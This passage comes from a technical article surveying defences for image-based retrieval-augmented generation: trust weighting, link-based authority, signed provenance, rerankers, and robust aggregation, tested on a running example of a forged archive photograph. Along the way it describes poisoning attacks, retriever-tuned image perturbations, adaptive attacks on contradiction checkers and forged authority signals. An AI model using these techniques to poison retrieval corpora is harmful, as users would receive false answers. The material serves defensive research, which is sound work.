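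Liang and colleagues did not compare the edited pictures with outside captions, so we can only infer that the similarity check would miss them. The original and edited versions nearly always had similar image embeddings, but that doesn't determine how either version would score against a given caption. The check would probably miss the edited pictures because the caption describes the subject, which the edit doesn't change.

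### Bringing the question into the check

The user's question shows which detail matters. Rechecking the retrieval scores is the way to use the question that takes the least computation. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does this for text. Planted passages tend to be unusually similar to the question they target, so the filter removes retrieved passages whose similarity to the question exceeds a high percentile of the scores. The retriever has already computed these similarities, so the check adds almost no computation.

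Removing images that are too similar to the query could do harm when the forgeries are edited photographs. In the archive, the genuine front view scored 0.71 and the forgery 0.70, so a cutoff between them would remove the genuine picture and keep the forged one. The method suits dirty-label pairs better if the system compares images with images, because an exact copy of the photograph in the question has a similarity of 1. However, a tourist may have copied that photograph from a website that is also in the corpus, so the filter could remove a genuine image. An attacker can also crop the copy to lower its score.

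A more direct check is to give a vision-language model the question and have it describe each retrieved image. Its description of the forged front view would then include the green door, but the stored caption doesn't, so the system still needs something else to compare the description with.

A system could check an image against the model's own knowledge by answering the question once with the image and once without, and treating a disagreement as a warning. Accuracy figures from Liang and colleagues show that this would raise many false alarms. Genuine images raised the six models' accuracy by about 34 percentage points, so for at least that share of the questions, a genuine image turned a wrong answer into a right one and would trigger a false alarm. On the harder half of the questions, which two screening models had both got wrong, accuracy was 73.7 percent with the image and 20.6 percent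 without, so false alarms would reach at least 53 percent. The edited images also misled the models more often on these harder questions, 76.4 percent of the time compared with 63.3 percent on the easier half.

Checks that depend on the question also have to run while the user waits. Captioning an archive of 5,000 photographs takes 5,000 model calls, which only have to be made once. But if visitors ask 2,000 questions a day and the system inspects five images for each, it makes 10,000 extra calls every day. The calls for one question can run in parallel, which limits the delay but doesn't reduce the cost.

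## Weighting images by source and provenance

A well-made semantic edit can pass checks on its pixels, its caption and its relevance. Source weighting bases trust in an image on where it came from, regardless of what it shows. A photograph from a town archive's negatives gets more weight than one from an account opened yesterday, even if the two look equally convincing. This is particularly useful against edited photographs, because an attacker can copy the content of a genuine picture more easily than fake its origin.

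### Multiplying relevance by trust

The simplest rule multiplies the similarity between the question q and the item x by a trust value T for the item's source, between 0 and 1:

score(q, x) = sim(q, x) · T(source of x)

Suppose the archive sets T at 0.9 for its own collection and 0.5 for unknown uploaders, and passes one photograph to the model. The archive has a view of the old post office from across the square but no genuine view of the front. The table uses invented numbers to apply the rule to two questions.

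| Question | Photograph | Source | Similarity | Trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of the door | Forged front view, green door | Unknown | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Color of the door | View from across the square | Archive | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Windows in the sorting room | The sorting room | Unknown | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Windows in the sorting room | View from across the square | Archive | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

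On the first question, the rule discards the forgery even though it is more relevant, and the model receives a picture in which the red door is small but visible. On the second, a resident uploaded the only photograph of the sorting room. The same rule discards it and returns a view of the outside, which can't answer the question.

With these trust values, an unknown upload outranks the best trusted picture only if its similarity is more than 1.8 times as high (0.9 divided by 0.5). Few images could reach that ratio. Even the universal hub that Zhang and colleagues optimized had an average similarity to captions only about 1.26 times that of a photograph to its own caption. A gap this wide therefore works almost like a list of permitted sources. It stops hubs, perturbed images and edited images, but it also excludes most honest uploads from unknown sources. With trust values of 0.9 and 0.8,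 relevance would decide more cases, but the protection would be weak. The forged front view would lose only narrowly, 0.56 to 0.58, and a forgery with a similarity of 0.73 would win.

### Computing trust from links

Someone has to supply the trust values. An operator can set them by hand for a few dozen sources, but not for a crawl of the web. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *RAGRank*, calculate them for collections of reports on computer attacks, where a new threat often has no established facts to check a report against. They borrow PageRank, the method that Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A document gains authority when other documents cite it, and more when those documents have authority themselves:

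α(dᵢ) = (1 − β)/n + β Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖ) · α(dⱼ)

Here α is the authority of a document, n the number of documents, wⱼᵢ the strength of the citation from document j to document i, and β a constant set to 0.85. The fraction divides a document's authority among the documents it cites.

In a corpus of four documents, two reports cite only an earlier, genuine report, and nobody cites the fourth document, a forgery. The forgery and the two later reports each score 0.15/4 = 0.0375. The genuine report scores 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375 + 0.0375) = 0.101, or 2.7 times as much as the forgery. But if the attacker adds two pages that cite only the forgery, the forgery and the genuine report both score 0.0675. Link-based authority therefore protects best when it is hard for an attacker to add documents that cite the forgery.

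Many collections contain no citations, so Jia and colleagues had a language model, Gemma 2 27B, infer them. The model rated how much two documents had in common, and a later document counted as citing an earlier one if it continued the same discussion. The researchers then reduced the authority of older documents by one percentage point for each month past a set age and added a bonus for authors whose earlier documents had high authority.

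The system retrieves twice as many items as it needs by similarity, reorders them by authority alone, and keeps the top half. Its designers decided against a weighted sum of similarity and authority because a prominent document could then displace a more relevant one. Retrieving by similarity first keeps out authoritative material on other subjects, but the system would still drop the sorting-room photograph. With one place to fill, it would retrieve that photograph and the view from across the square, then keep the view because the archive has more authority.

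On MS MARCO, a standard question-answering collection, accuracy improved by about 10 to 15 percent in most tests with one to five planted documents per question. MS MARCO lacks authors and dates, so the tests left out the adjustments for both. The answering model was also instructed to prefer high-authority documents, which may account for part of the gain.

A smaller demonstration used about 300 excerpts on hacker groups and five questions. On four questions, the highest-scoring correct source scored between 0.85 and 0.94, the highest-scoring planted source scored at most 0.33, and the system answered correctly. On the fifth, the search retrieved only planted documents, and the system gave no answer. Reordering the results can't help when none of them are genuine, which will happen often with photographs of an obscure subject.

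Photographs don't cite one another, but an operator could count the articles that reproduce a picture or have a model infer links from captions. When Jia and colleagues inferred links between text documents, their model sometimes connected clean documents to malicious ones because the malicious ones also contained correct facts. An edited photograph is almost entirely correct, so a link inferred from its content would probably give it as much authority as the original. New uploads also have no citations yet, so a genuine photograph taken this morning starts with the same minimum authority as a forgery, and only the uploader's record can distinguish them.

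### Using rank to settle contradictions

The multiplication rule applies trust to every item, even when nothing contradicts the untrusted one. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) applies trust only when items disagree. Its method is designed for web search and uses the search engine's ranking as the measure of reliability, because search companies have spent two decades making high positions hard to manipulate.

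The system first has a language model answer the question from each retrieved document separately. A second model estimates the probability that each pair of answers contradicts each other, and the system treats two documents as conflicting if that probability exceeds 0.5. It then looks for the largest set of documents with no conflicts among them, a form of majority voting. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents. The language model writes the final answer from the chosen set alone. With 20 documents there are about a million possible sets, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

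In one of the study's illustrations, two of five documents are planted. Documents 1, 2 and 3 form a consistent set, and so do documents 1, 2 and 5. The system chooses the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5.

The method compares answers rather than documents, so it should run on photographs if a vision-language model writes the answers. In their tests, Shen and colleagues told the model to say it didn't know when a document lacked the answer, and they removed those documents before looking for contradictions. This step would remove the photographs of the outside and keep the resident's picture of the sorting room. It would also leave a forgery unchallenged if no genuine image answered the same question.

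The forged front view of the door leads to the answer "green", and the genuine view from across the square leads to "red". Because the answers conflict, each image forms a consistent set of one, and the final answer comes from the higher-ranked image. If the archive ranks images by trust in their source, the genuine view ranks first. If it ranks them by similarity, as image retrieval normally does, the forgery ranks first, with a score of 0.70 to the genuine view's 0.64.

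**The guarantee.** With a perfect contradiction checker, the chosen set consists of exactly the genuine documents whenever planted ones are a minority. This assumes that all genuine documents are relevant and agree. For an imperfect checker, the theorem requires that the attacker control at most a fifth of the k retrieved documents. Let m be the number of genuine ones. The checker may wrongly report a contradiction between two genuine answers with a probability of less than μ/m, and may miss one between a genuine and a planted answer with a probability of less than

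((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)e·m)

where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If both conditions hold and k is large enough, the probability that any planted document gets into the set shrinks exponentially as k grows.

For 20 documents, four of them planted, and μ = 0.25, the checker can miss up to about 25 percent of real contradictions but must raise false alarms on fewer than 1.6 percent of genuine pairs. The false-alarm limit gets stricter with every added document, so retrieving more helps only if the checker is accurate enough. In simulations by Shen and colleagues, the defense tolerated more false alarms. Even with false alarms on 5 percent of pairs, planted documents almost never got into the set until there were more than about three among 10 or seven among 20.

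The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent, which is doubtful for photographs. If five genuine pictures all show the door from across the square, too small for the model to read its color reliably, the model may make the same error on all five.

The table shows results when GPT-4o mini writes answers from ten documents, one of which contains a false statement. Each cell gives the score without the defense, then with it. The first two rows are percentages of correct answers, and the third is a quality score from 0 to 100. GPT-4o graded all the answers.

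| Task | No poison | False document ranked first | False document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, news questions | 77 → 76 | 45 → 70 | 55 → 76 |
| Natural Questions | 66.6 → 66.0 | 58.6 → 64.2 | 63.6 → 65.8 |
| Writing biographies | 81.0 → 80.1 | 75.2 → 79.3 | 72.9 → 79.9 |

The defense lowers scores by at most one point on clean data here and recovers most of what poisoning takes away, especially when the false document ranks last. Answering from ten documents one by one raised the typical response time from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with the open model Mistral 7B on one A100 processor.

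For 50 documents, Shen and colleagues' system samples 20 pairs, favoring high-ranked documents. It writes an answer from each pair and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. Each document has 10 percent less weight than the one ranked above it, so the first holds about 10 percent of the total weight and the last about 0.06 percent.

This makes the defense strong against low-ranked poison but weak against poison at the top. In tests on RealtimeQA with Mistral 7B, a planted document containing an instruction to the model was among the documents used to produce the final answer for 61.4 percent of questions when it ranked first, 12.3 percent when it ranked 25th, and 0.8 percent when it ranked last. Even when the planted document ranked first, accuracy was 55.2 percent, compared with 38.8 percent without the defense.

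The study's adaptive attack targets the contradiction checker. The planted document leads the model to offer the correct and false answers as alternatives, which the checker rarely flags as contradicting the correct one. When ranked first, this document reached the final selection for 72.4 percent of questions instead of 61.4 percent. Yet accuracy rose slightly, from 55.2 to 57.8 percent. Presenting both answers helped the document pass the checker but weakened the attack, because the model often gave the correct answer when it also had documents that gave only that one.

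An attacker could instead target the ranking, which is the greater worry for images. The tests placed the planted document at chosen positions, so they didn't measure how hard it is to reach those positions. Shen and colleagues also re-sorted Google's results with a model that scores relevance, because the search snippets were often cut short. The ranks therefore reflected how well a passage matched the question more than how reputable the website was.

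In an image corpus, the attacker usually tries to get an image ranked first. Liang and colleagues' edited photographs ranked first for most questions, and attackers optimize perturbed images to do the same. An operator who feeds similarity ranks into this method would therefore give the most weight to images in the positions attackers target. The sampling version also accepts explicit reliability scores, which an image archive could base on an image's uploader or collection.

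### Choosing between memory, text and images

*Trust Before Fusion* includes images, but it uses "source" to mean the kind of evidence rather than its publisher. For each question, the system prepares three answers: one from the model's memory, one from retrieved text, and one from that text together with an image. It then chooses among them.

Field-Selector, the version with the best score, gives a language model the question, the three answers, the text with its web addresses, and the image's title, caption and source page. The model rates the text as trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious, and proposes which answer to use. Unless the rating is "trustworthy", a fixed rule overrides the proposal and returns the answer from memory.

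The test used 110 factual questions, each paired with clean or false text and with a clean image or one of seven altered versions. The alterations were a false caption, a picture swapped in from another question, an edited scene, a false claim printed on the picture, a small patch optimized to suggest a wrong concept, a blend of two pictures, and a picture redrawn in the style of another. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well clean reference material supported it. The table shows the averages with GPT-4o mini.

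| Answer based on | Clean text | False text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Text | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.675 |
| Text and image | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
| Text if rated trustworthy, otherwise memory | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Field-Selector's choice | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |

The fourth row shows a simpler gate that ignores images. Field-Selector beat it by 1.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.6 to 3.6, so the test doesn't establish that considering the image's metadata helped. Field-Selector also rarely used images, choosing the answer based on both text and image in 6.0 percent of cases with clean text and in none with false text.

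This is largely because text could answer the questions. When the text was clean, altering the image changed the average score by at most 2.6 points for any of the methods that used images, while falsifying the text beside a clean image lowered it by 9.3 to 42.4 points. When the answer is visible only in a picture, a model's memory is a poor substitute. On the questions that Liang and colleagues used, losing the genuine image lowered accuracy by about 34 points, so wrongly distrusting genuine images would substantially reduce accuracy.

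The method's results also depend on which model does the rating. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Field-Selector raised the score on false text from 0.287 to 0.607 but lowered it on clean text from 0.845 to 0.611. With Llama 3.2 11B, it scored 0.255 on questions with false text, lower than the 0.376 from using everything.

Field-Selector has no record of a publisher's reputation and no signature to verify. It instructs the model to judge only the content shown, which an attacker can write. AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), adds signals of authority from the relevant field to a single planted document. An attacker could do the same with images by putting a museum's letterhead on a forged scan or crediting a news agency in a caption. A trust value therefore needs to be based on something the uploader can't simply type in.

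### What a signature on an image proves

A digital signature can provide that. The best-known standard for signing an image's history comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organizations. A camera, an editing program or a publisher attaches signed records, called Content Credentials, to the file. A record can state which device took the picture, when, and what edits followed, and it contains a cryptographic hash of the image data. The signer signs the record with a private key, and a certificate links that key to a named organization or product.

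An operator who wants to rely on the record has to check three things:

accept(x) = [H(x) = h] and [signature valid] and [signer ∈ S]

H(x) is the hash of the file as received, h is the hash in the record, and S is the set of signers the operator trusts. The first two checks are mathematical, and if both succeed, whoever held the key signed these statements and nobody has changed the image data since. The third check depends on the operator's decision about which signers to trust.

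The signature doesn't prove that the picture is true. Someone could turn the post office door green in a program that supports the standard, and the result could carry a valid record that lists the edit. A dishonest signer could leave the edit out. A camera can also sign a staged scene, or a photograph of a screen showing a forgery, and the record would correctly show that this camera took this picture. An archive should therefore decide how much to trust an item by who signed it and which edits the record lists, not merely by whether its credentials are valid.

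Records also get lost, because they are usually stored in the file's metadata, which many websites remove when they resize or recompress an upload. If the metadata survives but the image data has changed, the hash no longer matches. Someone who reposts a picture can attach a new record, but that record covers only the reposted copy. An attacker can also delete a record that would reveal a forgery, so a missing record is weak evidence of whether an image is genuine or forged.

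A rule that admits only signed images therefore has a price that depends on how many genuine ones still carry an acceptable record. As a rough guide, let s be that share, and suppose that each question has one useful photograph and that the model answers without a picture when the rule rejects it. With the accuracies that Liang and colleagues measured without and with the genuine image, clean accuracy would be

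49.3 + 34.3 · s percent

That figure is 52.7 percent at s = 0.1 and 80.2 percent at s = 0.9. An operator can measure s on a sample of the corpus before choosing such a rule. Where s is low, it makes more sense to give extra weight to signed images from known sources and rank unsigned ones on their other qualities.

The standard also allows the use of an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture to find a stored copy of a lost record. This lookup can work even after recompression, but it relies on resemblance, as perceptual hashes do. The forged front view might resemble the genuine one closely enough to retrieve its record, so the operator would have to compare the upload with the original before giving it any credit.

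Like forgery detection, these checks need the original uploaded file, because resizing, purification and rendering a document as a page screenshot all alter the image data. The system can store the result beside the embedding for the retriever to use. An archive can also sign its own scans of old prints, which have no camera signature. The archive's signature shows that it vouches for the scan, which is more useful to many users than a camera signature.

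### When a trusted source carries the poison

All these methods help an attacker who gets into a trusted source. In the first example, if the forged front view entered through the archive's own upload account, its trust would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and its score from 0.35 to 0.63, ahead of the genuine picture's 0.58. An attacker with a stolen signing key gets the same advantage and can sign many images, until the issuer revokes the certificate and the systems that rely on it check for revocation.

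An attacker can sometimes publish on a trusted site without stealing anything. In Jia and colleagues' demonstration, the most authoritative correct source for three of the five questions was Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. If the whole site had one trust value, a new forgery would get the same weight as a photograph that editors have examined for years. For such sites, trust values should apply to individual uploaders or file versions.

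Recording the origin of every item also helps after an attack. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, treats tracing a bad answer to its source as a separate stage of defense. Once the archive has identified one forged photograph, it can withdraw everything else from the same account or key, including images that no detector would have flagged.

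## Rerankers that read images

A retriever compares the question with precomputed image vectors and returns N candidates. A reranker then scores each candidate again by comparing the question with the image directly, which is slower, and the best K go to the answering model. If the reranker is a vision-language model, it can examine the post office door because the question is about the door. No check at indexing time could use the question this way, because it runs before the question is asked.

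### How the score works

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker*, describe a simple version. For each candidate, the model receives the image, its caption and the question, along with an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the image is relevant. The system then reads off the raw scores that the model gave to the two possible answers:

p = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

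Here a is the score for "Yes" and b is the score for "No". The value of p depends only on the difference between them. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.88 when a is higher by 2.

Suppose an attacker has changed the pixels of the town archive's beach photograph so that its vector is close to that of the question about the old post office's door. The archive also contains the forged front view, whose caption mentions the green door. The numbers in this example are invented.

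| Photograph | Similarity | a − b | p | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, perturbed | 0.78 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Old post office, front view | 0.71 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Forged front view, green door | 0.70 | 2.6 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Old post office from across the square | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 3 |
| New post office | 0.52 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 4 |

With K = 1, the retriever alone would have passed the beach image to the answering model. The reranker puts that image last, because pixel changes tuned to one encoder don't make a beach look like a post office to a different model. But it moves the forgery from third place to first. Its score measures only relevance, and the forgery's false caption gives a door color, so the forgery appears to answer the question more directly than the genuine photograph does.

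Reranking also gives a planted image another chance when K is 1, because the image no longer has to rank first in the initial search. It only has to reach the top five and then rank first after reranking. The genuine front view, which shows the red door, comes second, so the answering model never receives it.

Research on text shows that wording can raise an item's rank. Bigdeli and Khosrojerdi (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, promoted passages in neural rankers without access to the rankers' internals, while keeping the passages fluent and close to their original meaning. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) got similar results by adding short, natural text to item descriptions, and the additions also worked on models they weren't designed for. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a shop listing for an engine hose that recounts why a buyer chose it and disparages competing products. Safety classifiers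 and perplexity filters let such text through. An attacker can use the same methods in image captions whenever the reranker reads them.

### One planted pair per question

*MM-PoisonRAG*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, has the most detailed measurements of a reranker under attack. In its localized attack, the attacker plants one false caption per question, with a matching AI-generated picture. A black-box attacker does only this, while an attacker with access to the retriever, CLIP, also tunes the picture's pixels to it.

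The tests used 125 questions and 229 stored items from MultimodalQA, and 1,261 questions and 2,115 items from WebQA. The reranker chose from five candidates and passed one item to the answering model for MultimodalQA, or two for WebQA. The table gives percentages for MultimodalQA, with LLaVA as both reranker and answering model. Each clean figure is the figure under attack plus the drop that the study reports.

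| Planted pair | Reranker reads | Genuine pair passed on | Planted pair passed on | Correct answers, clean → attacked | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | No reranker | 53.6 | 36.0 | 59.2 → 41.6 | 22.4 |
| Black-box | Image | 40.8 | 43.2 | 51.2 → 33.6 | 36.8 |
| Black-box | Image and caption | 37.6 | 55.2 | 56.8 → 33.6 | 40.0 |
| Tuned to CLIP | No reranker | 8.8 | 88.8 | 59.2 → 11.2 | 56.8 |
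| Tuned to CLIP | Image | 28.0 | 60.8 | 51.2 → 23.2 | 47.2 |
| Tuned to CLIP | Image and caption | 23.2 | 74.4 | 56.8 → 19.2 | 48.8 |

The retriever, the answering model and the planted pairs stay the same within each half of the table, so the differences show the effect of the second stage. That effect combines two changes, the longer candidate list and the new scores. Separating them would require knowing how often the planted pair was among the five candidates, which the study doesn't report.

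The reranker filters out some of the planted pairs tuned to CLIP and roughly doubles the share of correct answers. The protection is still poor, because the model gives the attacker's answer to almost half the questions.

Against black-box pairs, the reranker makes the attack more successful. When the reranker reads captions, the attacker's share of answers rises from 22.4 to 40.0 percent, and the attack lowers accuracy by 23.2 points, compared with 17.6 without a reranker. A reranker that reads only images lowers accuracy by eight points even on clean data. The attack then lowers it by another 17.6 points, the same as without a reranker, but many more of the wrong answers are the attacker's.

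Adding captions restores most of the clean accuracy that the image-only reranker loses, but it also makes the attack more likely to succeed. An operator who hides captions from the reranker therefore loses some accuracy and modestly reduces the attacker's success.

A reranker that is better at recognizing relevant items can also pass on more planted ones. On clean data, Qwen-VL-Chat, reading images and captions, raised the share of genuine pairs passed on from 83.2 to 88.0 percent. Under the black-box attack, it raised the share of planted pairs passed on from 36.0 to 68.8 percent, because those pairs were relevant too. The rate at which the system gave the attacker's answer rose from 26.4 to 46.4 percent, the highest black-box rate in the study.

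Further tests in *MM-PoisonRAG* varied either how the attacker made the image-caption pairs or which retriever the system used. The table shows how often the system passed the planted pair to the generator and gave the attacker's answer, both without a reranker and with LLaVA reranking by image and caption.

| Change to the test | Planted pair passed on | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, pictures from DALL·E 3 | 15.2 → 43.2 | 13.6 → 31.2 |
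| Black-box, captions from a weaker language model | 25.6 → 29.6 | 11.2 → 21.6 |
| Tuned to CLIP, system uses OpenCLIP | 52.8 → 68.8 | 32.8 → 46.4 |
| Tuned to CLIP, captions from a weaker language model | 100.0 → 58.4 | 45.6 → 31.2 |

In the third row, pixels tuned to CLIP gave the attacker less of an advantage with OpenCLIP, a related retriever, and the reranker again increased the attack's success. Reranking seems to help when a planted item ranks high mostly because its embedding was manipulated. If the item could already reach the top five on its content, reranking tends to raise it further. Weaker captions limit this effect, presumably because they answer the question less well.

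On WebQA, the reranker made little difference in tests that all used LLaVA. The model gave the attacker's answer 19.4 to 20.2 percent of the time with black-box pairs and 22.2 to 23.0 percent with tuned ones. The researchers suggest that a genuine item in second place gives the model a chance to answer correctly.

Both rerankers are more than two years old. Each of the 125 questions counts for 0.8 points. The planted pictures were also created from scratch rather than edited from genuine photographs. An edit that changes only the door and keeps the rest of the scene should pass a relevance test about as easily as the original, but nobody seems to have measured this.

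### One attack on every question

The globalized attack in *MM-PoisonRAG* has two versions. In one, the attacker knows only the retriever and plants five items, each captioned as relevant, that are meant to rank highly for every question. In the other, the attacker knows the retriever, the reranker and the answering model, and tunes a single image to all three. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the same model reranks and answers. Without an attack, accuracy was 46 to 59 percent on MultimodalQA and 21 to 26 percent on WebQA.

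| Attacker knows | Questions and model | No reranker | Reranker reads image | Reranker reads image and caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | MultimodalQA, LLaVA | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Retriever | MultimodalQA, Qwen | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Retriever | WebQA, LLaVA | 13.4 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Retriever | WebQA, Qwen | 14.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| All three | MultimodalQA, LLaVA | 9.6 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| All three | MultimodalQA, Qwen | 1.6 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
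| All three | WebQA, LLaVA | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All three | WebQA, Qwen | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The first four rows provide little evidence of how well the reranker judges images. Five planted items probably filled all five candidate places, and a reranker can't promote a genuine image that it never receives. The genuine image got through for 1.6 percent of questions on MultimodalQA, with or without reranking, and for none on WebQA. Five other captions worked equally well in a further test, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that the captions made the reranker favor the planted items. Using twenty candidates instead of five might have changed the result, but would have required four times as many model calls.

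A single poisoned image leaves room for genuine candidates, and on MultimodalQA the reranker recovered some correct answers even though the attacker had tuned the image to it. The number depended on how the attack balanced its three aims, and the researchers tried 14 balances on Qwen. When the reranker read only images, accuracy ranged from 0.8 to 31.2 percent, so an attacker who chose the balance well would remove almost all of the reranker's benefit.

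On WebQA, accuracy was close to zero even though the system still passed 42 to 55 percent of the genuine images to the model. The planted image had to fill only one of the two places to stop the model from answering.

Using different models for reranking and answering helped more. With LLaVA as the reranker and Qwen writing the answers, the single image lowered accuracy on MultimodalQA only from 49.6 to 47.2 percent without captions and from 51.2 to 46.4 with them, though the attacker had optimized against both models. The researchers attribute this to the models' different embedding spaces, which make it harder to tune one image for both. The arrangement worked less well on WebQA, where accuracy fell from 20.9 to 11.0 percent without captions and from 21.7 to 5.8 with them. Using different models did nothing against the five items tuned to the retriever and little against localized pairs,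 which need no access to the answering model.

### Training a reranker on clean data

*MM-PoisonRAG* seems to have used its rerankers as released, without training them for the task. Chen and colleagues found that such training makes a large difference to ranking quality. Before it, LLaVA 1.5 reranked 20 candidates from CLIP on MultimodalQA and put the right image first for 72.6 percent of questions, compared with 84.8 percent for CLIP alone. They then trained it, with the captions included, to answer "Yes" for genuine matches and "No" for similar but wrong images, a method they call knowledge-enhanced reranking. The share rose to 98.3 percent, the maximum possible, because CLIP's 20 candidates included the right image for only that share of questions.

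They also discard candidates with p below 0.5. On WebQA, this raised precision (the share of retained images that are relevant) from 59.3 to 74.9 percent, while recall (the share of relevant images that are retained) fell only from 82.1 to 80.6 percent. A stricter threshold raised precision to 88.3 percent but lowered recall to 68.3 percent. In the archive example, a threshold of 0.5 removes the image of the beach and one of 0.7 also removes the view from across the square, but the forgery passes both.

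The second part of their method, noise-injected training, prepares the answering model for irrelevant images that get past the reranker. Some training questions come with an extra image that doesn't help. The training also compares the clear image v with a copy v′ covered in random noise, and gives each word y of the correct answer a weight based on

w = ℓ(y | v) − ℓ(y | v′)

where ℓ is the model's raw score for the word. If "red" scores 6 with the clear photograph and 1 with the noisy one, its weight is 5. A word such as "the", which the model can predict without seeing anything, gets a weight near zero. (These scores are invented.) The model therefore learns most from the words that depend on the picture.

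With the small model InternVL2-2B, the full system answered 64.3 percent of WebQA questions correctly, compared with 62.4 percent after training without either kind of noise, so the noise added about two points. The untrained answering model reached 46.6 percent with the same reranker and threshold, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the task.

These results are on clean data, and the study reports none against planted images. Random noise differs from pixel changes optimized by an attacker, and the misleading images in training were genuine pictures of something else. A trained reranker would probably be better at demoting the perturbed beach, but it might also favor the forged front view more strongly, since its training rewards images that closely match the question. Training the answering model to rely more on what a picture shows also offers no protection when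 the picture shows the wrong color.

### Selecting fragments of evidence

A newer approach ranks parts of items by how useful they are to the answering model. *Purifying Multimodal Retrieval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the top 15 retrieved items into smaller pieces. The system repeatedly halves each text and keeps the better half as long as this improves relevance, and it crops images to the regions that match the question. A selector then passes the five best pieces to the answering model. The method doesn't remove perturbations from images, despite the paper's title.

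To train the selector, the researchers measure how much a fragment f raises a large model's confidence in the correct answer y to a question x:

gain(f) = (1/|y|) Σᵢ [ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, f) − log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x) ]

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose the answer is the single word "red", and the model gives it a probability of 0.3 without any evidence. A crop of the genuine red door raises the probability to 0.9, for a gain of log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. A crop of the forged green door lowers it to 0.05, for a gain of −1.79. Fragments with a gain above 0.2 count as useful in training.

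The measure correlates well with answer quality. When the answering model received a single fragment, it was right 92 percent of the time if the gain was above 0.2 and 32 percent of the time if the gain was zero or negative. Selecting fragments raised a score for overlap with reference answers by up to 27 percent compared with selecting whole items by a similar measure. Most of the benefit came from text. With Qwen2.5-VL, the score more than doubled on questions with text evidence but rose by only about 3 percent on those with images. Average response time fell slightly, from 2.53 to 2.38 seconds, because the answering model received less input.

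The gain would expose the forged door, but calculating it requires the correct answer, which is available only during training. In use, the selector receives only the question and the fragment, so a crop of a green door looks as useful as a crop of a red one. Wang and colleagues trained the selector to separate helpful material from distractions but did not test it against poison. Cropping would discard part of a perturbation spread across a whole image, although the system also keeps the original image among the candidates. Cropping could help an attacker who makes a semantic edit, because it isolates the altered detail and gives it one of the five places.

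## Aggregating answers from several retrieved images

A reranker chooses which items to pass on, but the answering model still reads them together, so one forgery can sway the whole reply. Robust aggregation methods such as ReliabilityRAG have the model answer from each retrieved item separately, then combine the answers so that a few bad items can't determine the result. This approach is attractive against edited photographs that pass every check on their pixels, captions and relevance, because it doesn't require recognizing a forgery.

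*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, RobustRAG. It was built for text, but answering from each item alone works just as well with images if a vision-language model writes the answers. Combining the answers is harder with images, because it depends on how many of the retrieved images show the answer.

### Counting keywords

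RobustRAG divides the k retrieved passages, in ranked order, into groups, with one passage per group by default. A language model answers the question from each group separately, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. Because each passage belongs to only one group, b poisoned passages can affect at most b answers.

Counting identical answers would not work well, since "red" and "The door was painted red" are different strings. RobustRAG instead extracts keywords and counts how many answers contain each one. A keyword counts once per answer, so a planted passage that makes the model repeat "green" fifty times adds only one to the count for "green". The system then drops every keyword with a count below the threshold

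μ = min(α · n, β)

Here n is the number of groups that gave an answer, and the operator chooses α and β. The model receives the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without any passages, and writes the final answer.

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. If ten passages all yield an answer, the threshold μ is 2, and the filter removes a false keyword that comes from a single planted passage. If only five yield an answer, μ is 1 and every keyword survives. The filter therefore needs at least six answers to remove a lone false keyword. A web search for text often returns that many useful passages, but an image search may not, because many of the retrieved pictures won't show the detail in question. An operator could raise α to 0.4, the value Xiang and colleagues used for longer texts. Three answers would then be enough, with μ at 1.2, but higher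 thresholds also remove more correct keywords.

### Adding up probabilities

Extracting keywords loses information when the answer is long, such as a biography. A second version of RobustRAG therefore combines the groups at every token, adding up the next-token probabilities the model computes from each group separately. It leaves out groups from which the model would almost certainly reply "I don't know". If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the system writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise, it writes the token the model would choose without any retrieved material.

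One group's probabilities add up to 1, so a single planted passage can change the lead by at most 1. With η = 0, the setting for short answers, the highest total always wins. With η = 1, a token needs a lead of more than 1, so a single planted passage can't insert its own token if the genuine passages favor another one even slightly. At most, it can make the system fall back on the model's memory.

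### What the certificate guarantees

RobustRAG provides a certificate, which is a proven lower bound on answer quality when an attacker inserts up to b passages with any content at any rank. The bound holds even against an adaptive attacker who knows the models, the settings and the question.

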